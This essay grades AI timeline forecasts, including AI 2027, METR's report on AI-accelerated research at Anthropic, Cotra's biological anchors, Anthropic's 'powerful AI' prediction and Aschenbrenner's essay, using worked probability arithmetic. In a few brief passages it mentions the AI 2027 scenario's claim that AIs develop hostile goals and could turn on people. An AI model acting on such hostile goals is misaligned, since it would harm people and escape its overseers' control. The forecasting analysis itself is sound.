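
Titotal's main objection has held up well. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* listed the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because different assumptions about that growth can lead to vastly different predictions. The objection would be a fair criticism of the 2025 model even if AI automates coding in 2027.

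### Longer dates and misleading headlines

The AI Futures Project has published its authors' median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
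| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. A median moves a little later whenever time passes without the event, but nine months can't explain a shift that large unless he had thought AGI quite likely to arrive in 2025. He had changed his mind, writing in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

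Some newspapers made the change look larger by mixing up modes and medians. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. Three publications, including the Guardian, implied that the team had been confident about 2027.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It should also have expected readers to treat the year in the title as the forecast.

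### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the team compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The overall estimate was about 65%.

That figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging within categories first, so that computing power didn't dominate, gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because it was more sure how much computing power AI companies would have than what they could achieve with it. That is a sensible reason, but evaluators should choose their method before they see the results.

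The choice makes a large difference to the implied dates. The scenario's takeoff, the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, so it starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing these by each pace gives:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
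| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it adjusted the dates implied by a 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was close to what Kokotajlo had actually forecast. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI would fully automate coding in 2028 if that pace continued, and his median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out.

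The team judged that most of the story's non-numerical predictions were on schedule. AI agents had appeared, for example, and had struggled to become widely used as personal assistants. But the team had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the actual lead was at most about two months. These grades are less informative than the numerical ones, because the predictions were looser and the team was grading its own predictions. The claims about AIs developing hostile goals were still untested, because that happens later in the scenario.

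The team also wrote that even at the end of 2026, it would probably be hard to predict with high confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Shorter dates in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, which marks the full automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said this was partly because METR had updated its test and the newest models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland thought they were doubling every 4.5 months.

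Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He reduced the length of task that an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80% reliability from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of his 18-month shift may have come from this one judgment. Readers can check it less easily than the new doubling time, because it rests on an impression rather than a trend.

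In August, the team estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also tried two alternatives to time horizons, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

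All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, still differed greatly:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
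| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If there is no Automated Coder by mid-2030, that will be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast but very little evidence against Lifland's, so it would be a mistake to give the whole team one grade.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

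Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main result from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
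| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum scores on many of the benchmarks. METR's staff don't know how well scores on tasks with clear answers reflect broader abilities.

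In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he thinks data on unreleased models rule out a single jump, with the model Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view, so outsiders who saw no clear acceleration earlier in the year were not necessarily careless. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

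Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The redacted evidence may be stronger than the published index, but METR says much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Outsiders have to judge METR's reliability instead of its argument. In its favor, METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer there.

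Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These figures don't independently confirm METR's estimate, since they all come from inside the same company.

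### Why doubling the pace is a large effect

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but wasn't part of this assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
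2. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. The range of two to three becomes four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them work about 12 times as fast. The match is encouraging, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain.

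Before this evidence appeared, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) stated that a fourfold speed-up of all employees' work would "radically" shorten the writer's timelines, but called such a speed-up very unlikely. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, the speed-up has now passed that level. A large revision by the writer would therefore follow from what they said in advance, rather than being an overreaction to the latest news.

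### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. A company with this AI would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. Before the update, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change in forecasts.

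From that report, they inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives roughly this figure. In their scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until about five months later. The scenario's factor of 1.5 in early 2026 covers only software progress, so it isn't directly comparable. If software and computing power contribute equally, making software progress 1.5 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.25 times as fast.

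This was unlikely under their own model. In the forecasts they had made less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

A result that surprising could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1.7-fold acceleration a 4% chance, and believed that METR would report one 90% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, they should put the chance at only 27%. If they instead believed that METR would report one 2% of the time if it wasn't real, they should put the chance at 65%. They would become confident in the figure only if they had started with great trust in METR or little trust in their own model.

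The low end of METR's range would not have been very surprising. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24. That is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

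| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
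| The team's main model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on the same company's data or on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

The last method keeps the model's assumptions and discards every run that doesn't match the new figure, so its prediction comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If a wrong assumption caused the surprise, those runs may give the right pace today for the wrong reasons and then predict the future badly. The authors looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They also said they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

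The direction of the update was justified, but its size depended heavily on judgment. Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Whether one arrives by the end of that year will be only weak evidence of who was right. If the team's probability were 60% and his were 45%, its arrival would favor the team by 1.3 to one, and its failure to arrive would favor him by 1.4 to one.

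### What Google DeepMind reported

If AI were now speeding up research everywhere, other leading companies should notice it too. But in October 2026, when Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress.

Weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

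Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress on its old trend. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it compares the company's pace with its past, whereas Kavukcuoglu's interview remark was about where the company's progress comes from. But a company's chief also knows things that its public documents leave out, and the situation may have changed since October.

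Google DeepMind's result is compatible with METR's, since Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research. But it does make a general acceleration less likely, and a forecast for the whole industry shouldn't treat Anthropic's pace as typical. A forecast of when the first company will build a superhuman AI researcher can give Anthropic more weight.

### Was the forecast refuted in 2025, or vindicated in 2026?

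At the end of 2025, it would have been wrong to call the AI 2027 forecast refuted. Everything the scenario is famous for was still more than a year away, and neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had thought AGI would probably arrive by 2027. Still, the evidence at the time favored slower progress, so they were right to lengthen their timelines. The shorter timelines of 2026 don't show that this was a mistake, because they rest on evidence that nobody had in 2025.

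Even the end of 2027 may not refute the original models. After some early revisions in 2025, they gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by then. Compare them with a skeptic who gave 5%:

| Result by the end of 2027 | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coders arrive | The models, by five to eight to one |
| They don't arrive | The skeptic, by 1.3 to 1.6 to one |

It is also too early to call the forecasts vindicated, because it is December 2026 and the scenario's main events are set in 2027 and later. AI 2027 deserves credit for predicting that AI would speed up AI research by automating coding first, which now seems to be happening in at least one company. That credit doesn't extend to the speed, since the August version of the authors' models gave less than a 4% chance of it happening this fast. The acceleration also came after a year in which most of the scenario's measurable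 predictions had run late.

The scenario's claim that superintelligence will follow within about a year of automated coding has hardly been tested. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The report contains even less evidence about whether such AI would turn on people, so readers who now trust AI 2027's authors more on dates have little new reason to trust them on extinction.

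### How a deliberate slowdown would affect the grade

Companies or governments might decide to slow AI development in 2027. The November forecast assumes they won't slow it substantially, and the August forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a serious slowdown happens and the superhuman AI researcher doesn't arrive, the authors can fairly say that their condition wasn't met, because they stated it in advance.

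This defense is weaker for the 2025 forecasts because the team clarified the condition only in August 2026. Readers in April 2025 could reasonably have taken those dates as predictions of what would actually happen, including any political response.

A slowdown would make a missed milestone weaker evidence against a forecast, but not worthless. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed and 30% with a slowdown, while a skeptic gives 10% and 5%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the result favors the skeptic by 2.3 to one at full speed and 1.4 to one with a slowdown. If it arrives despite a slowdown, the result favors the forecaster by six to one.

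Evaluators also shouldn't throw out the forecast just because a slowdown happens. Companies are most likely to slow down when they believe dangerous AI is close, so the decision may be evidence for short timelines. If evaluators discarded every such case, they would be left mainly with cases where progress was slow, and the forecast would look worse than it was.

The word "substantial" could cause the most disagreement. If a company delayed one training run by a few weeks while its research continued, the forecasters and their critics could argue about whether the condition still held. They could settle this now by agreeing on how long a pause has to last, how many companies have to join it and which kinds of research have to stop. They could also agree to extend the deadline by the time lost, which might be only a few days for a short delay to a single training run.

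## What do other AI forecasts graded early show?

*AI 2027* included dates and models, and its authors published their probabilities. Most AI forecasts are less specific, which makes them harder to grade. When Anthropic announced its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan in March 2025, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI", systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. It didn't give a probability or say what would show the forecast was wrong.

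### Making "powerful AI" testable

Ryan Greenblatt tried to supply what was missing in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Working mainly from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do nearly all of the following work without human help:

- AI research and development
- the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
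- most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the most generous reading of "early 2027". The first ability should be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

The probability was harder to infer. Anthropic's announcement said "we expect", but the document it submitted said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and put the chance at about 6% himself. His assumption affects how much the outcome will show:

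| What Anthropic meant | If powerful AI arrives in time | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Favors Anthropic by 8 to one | Favors Greenblatt by 1.9 to one |
| 25% | Favors Anthropic by 4 to one | Favors Greenblatt by 1.3 to one |

Greenblatt accepts that if powerful AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, this will be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgment. He still wants anyone who endorsed the prediction to then admit that it was wrong.

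### The milestones and what happened in 2026

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027 for all the evidence on Anthropic's forecast, so he worked out what should happen before then if it was right. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reaches roughly the predicted level in September 2027. He moved that date to March 2027 and allowed for real progress being about four months behind the scenario, which left about 60% of the scenario's time for the remaining events.

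His main measure was how much AI speeds up research engineers. A speed-up of five means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work five times as fast, including in meetings.

| Date | Milestone | Estimates from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.4 (start of 2026) |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | 1.6, then 1.75 |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | More than 2 |
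| September 2026 | 5 times | About 4 to 10 |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research and development | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

The estimates up to April are Greenblatt's own. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the speed-up at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by spring. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, he raised his estimate for research engineering to 1.75, with low confidence, in an April post for Redwood Research. That was just short of the March milestone. He had expected AI to reach 1.75 only at the end of 2026, so by his own estimate his forecast was about eight months too slow.

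The June figure comes from Kwa (2026), who works at METR. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This estimate doesn't show whether the speed-up had reached almost threefold, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with its assumptions.

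The highest September figure is Cotra's estimate, from November, that AI makes Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. The lower one comes from a formula in Greenblatt's April post:

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of all staff)^0.55 + ⅓

Like Cotra's calculation, this one accounts for how computing power limits progress. It uses Greenblatt's estimate that two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms. If AI alone doubled the pace of progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. If AI caused only 80% of METR's estimated doubling, they would have to work about four times as fast.

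METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused all of the increase, the formula gives a speed-up of 2 at the low end and 12 at the high end, so Anthropic could have been short of the June milestone or far beyond the September one.

Grading by self-reports would have given a different result from the start. *wunan's shortform* quotes a writer who pointed out in late 2025 that heavy users at Anthropic were already reporting a median twofold speed-up. At face value, that put the company ahead of the March 2026 milestone, but the writer suspected that the reports were inflated. In April 2026, Anthropic published a figure of four, while Greenblatt guessed 1.55 for all staff. The milestones have exact dates, but nobody had agreed how to measure them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities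 are also getting harder to measure.

The remaining milestones are much more demanding. As of early December 2026, no company had announced that it had fully automated research engineering. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. That would be too late for Anthropic's prediction. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The prediction still looks more likely to fail than succeed, but it is far too early to record it as a failure.

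### Have the forecasters updated?

Greenblatt said in advance how he would react if events kept to the predicted schedule until June 2026, with research engineers working about three times as fast and AI usually succeeding at tasks that take people several weeks. He would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, and his median would move to the start of 2031. At 15%, he would still think the prediction was probably wrong.

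It's debatable whether that condition was met, but he had already shortened his timelines by then. In his April update for Redwood Research, he also identified a specific mistake. He had expected that when results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, AI could manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. The actual factor seemed to be about 20, and possibly well over 100.

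His median for "AI R&D parity" was then early 2031. AI reaches parity when a company would be better off firing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He said a fourfold speed-up of staff would radically shorten his timelines. It would move this median to about late 2028, still well after Anthropic's deadline.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the original prediction. In May 2026, he put the chance that AI would be able to do AI research and development without humans by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Powerful AI would need that ability, so his forecast fits poorly with a 50% chance of powerful AI by mid-2027. Unless he meant well over 60%, it would leave little probability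 for the following 18 months. He may have become less confident, or Anthropic may never have meant 50%. Readers can't tell which because Anthropic didn't publish a number in 2025.

### Biological anchors, graded part by part

Graders can check more of a forecast when it is built from separate estimates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast that AGI would arrive around the 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using five guesses such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She then estimated how quickly that much computation would become available as companies spent more, hardware got cheaper, and better algorithms got more out of each calculation. Multiplying these three trends together gives the growth in "effective compute".

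In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare these parts with later data. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centers. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

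The effect of each error is easy to calculate. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as AI had in 2020, and growth stays constant:

| Growth in computing power per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 30% (forecast) | 22 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 30% (forecast) | 18 |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 200% (actual) | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 200% (actual) | 12 |

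Correcting the figures for algorithms alone removes most of the error. When Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander notes that 2030 matches what people now expect, but this only shows that the forecasts agree. Nobody can yet grade Cotra's estimate of how much computation AGI requires. If the true requirement is much higher, the corrected model's date will be too early. Errors in different parts of the model can also cancel out, so an accurate final date wouldn't show that every part was right.

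Cotra's original distribution gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. If AGI does arrive that early, her original forecast will look both overconfident and too late. She had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and by spring 2026 she expected AI research parity in early 2030.

### Who found the weak part in advance?

Cotra herself acknowledged in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that nobody has built.

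Halving every 16 months means progress of about 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment from 68% to 30% accounts for roughly a third of the error, and her choice of evidence for the rest. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, but they had many more left to find in training the most advanced AI.

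Three critics came close to the problem, for different reasons:

| Critic | Argument | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Nostalgebraist, a blogger | The model mostly assumes that Moore's law continues. Almost in passing: the algorithm forecast rests on one paper | The main objection mattered little, but the aside found the largest error |
| Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research | Algorithms would improve faster, and the model treats uncertain quantities as fixed numbers | Right on both, with two more years of data |
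| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant, so AGI would come sooner | Probably right that 2050 was too late, but no such new approach has appeared |

A grader who looked only at dates would give Yudkowsky the most credit. Alexander defends part of Yudkowsky's reasoning, that AGI would come before the 2050s because either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would find them slow and invent better ones. So far, existing methods have worked quickly. Hobbhahn's criticism was the most useful for repairing the model in advance, because he identified the number that was wrong and explained why the range of dates was too narrow.

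A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that one bad number ruined the forecast. Social pressure may have largely determined the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted others, without any intent to deceive, until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander says the smaller errors all pushed in the same direction as the big one, which fits this theory, but a few errors will often do that by chance. Forecasters could guard against this problem by committing to each estimate before they calculate the final date.

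### A scorecard of hits and misses

Each annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which its writers grade in the next edition. Since 2018 they have graded 69 predictions, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. They never edit the original wording, and they publish a reason for every verdict.

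These are good habits, but without probabilities the total is weak evidence of skill. If the average prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, about seven would have come true by luck, and 33 is outstanding. If the average chance was 50%, about 34 would have come true by luck. The writers say that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. This is plausible for many of the predictions, but readers have to estimate the odds themselves, after learning the results.

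A count of hits also can't show whether the writers were overconfident. Getting 33 hits would suggest excellent calibration if they had given every prediction a 50% chance, but overconfidence if they had given each one 90%, because about 62 should then have come true.

A success rate can depend more on how graders treat partial hits than on the forecasts themselves. The predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 45% if they count as half. Scores by topic are even less reliable. The 38% for geopolitics comes from four predictions, and changing one miss to a hit would have raised it to 63%.

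Hit-or-miss grading also discards information about timing. In 2023, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. Its writers graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true. They defend the grade because a forecast has to be able to fail when its deadline passes. They are right, but if they had also given probabilities for later years, the forecast could have failed at its deadline and still earned some credit for being right but early.

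Cotra's more recent forecasts include a range, which lets readers see how surprising a result would be, whereas a single number would almost certainly be wrong. Early in 2026, she predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that the answer would be below about 15 hours. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she already thought she had been too cautious.

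### Grades that can stay open

A different kind of scorecard appeared in mid-2026 for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027. Its compiler graded eight of the essay's main claims:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work; effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year; investment soars |
| Wrong | Open-source models fade, leaving US companies with a lasting advantage |
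| Open | AGI by 2027; a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion in 2027–2029; superintelligence giving a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

The compiler left the forecast of AGI by 2027 open because AI hadn't yet shown that it could do research from start to finish on its own but still had 18 months to do so. That restraint looks wise after METR's November report. If the compiler had marked the forecast wrong in the summer, they would have had to defend that grade within months. However, the "on track" verdict is no reason to favor Aschenbrenner over someone who expected the same growth in computing power but no AGI until 2045, because that person would also be on track.

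The compiler also stated in advance what would change the grades. The verdict of "wrong" would go back to "open" if open-source models, then three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. One reader objected that "wrong" was too harsh, because proprietary companies still led and investors clearly valued that lead. The compiler had graded the essay as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, but conceded that a narrower reading was possible. Stating a test in advance can't settle that kind of disagreement, but it stops the grader from changing the standard later.

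Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction a fixed date, which has protected it from a hasty verdict in the same way. In late 2025, he thought Anthropic could get substantial evidence that its prediction was wrong by mid-2026, or "maybe even right now". The evidence that arrived in 2026 mostly pointed toward the prediction being right, and anyone who had settled on a verdict in late 2025 would have missed it.

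Greenblatt was also right not to read much into an earlier missed prediction. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true, but he considered the share of code a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's staff were then reporting speed-ups of only 20% to 40%, even though AI was probably writing most of the code they kept. A critic who took the missed prediction as proof that Anthropic's timeline was hopeless would have been poorly prepared for what happened next.
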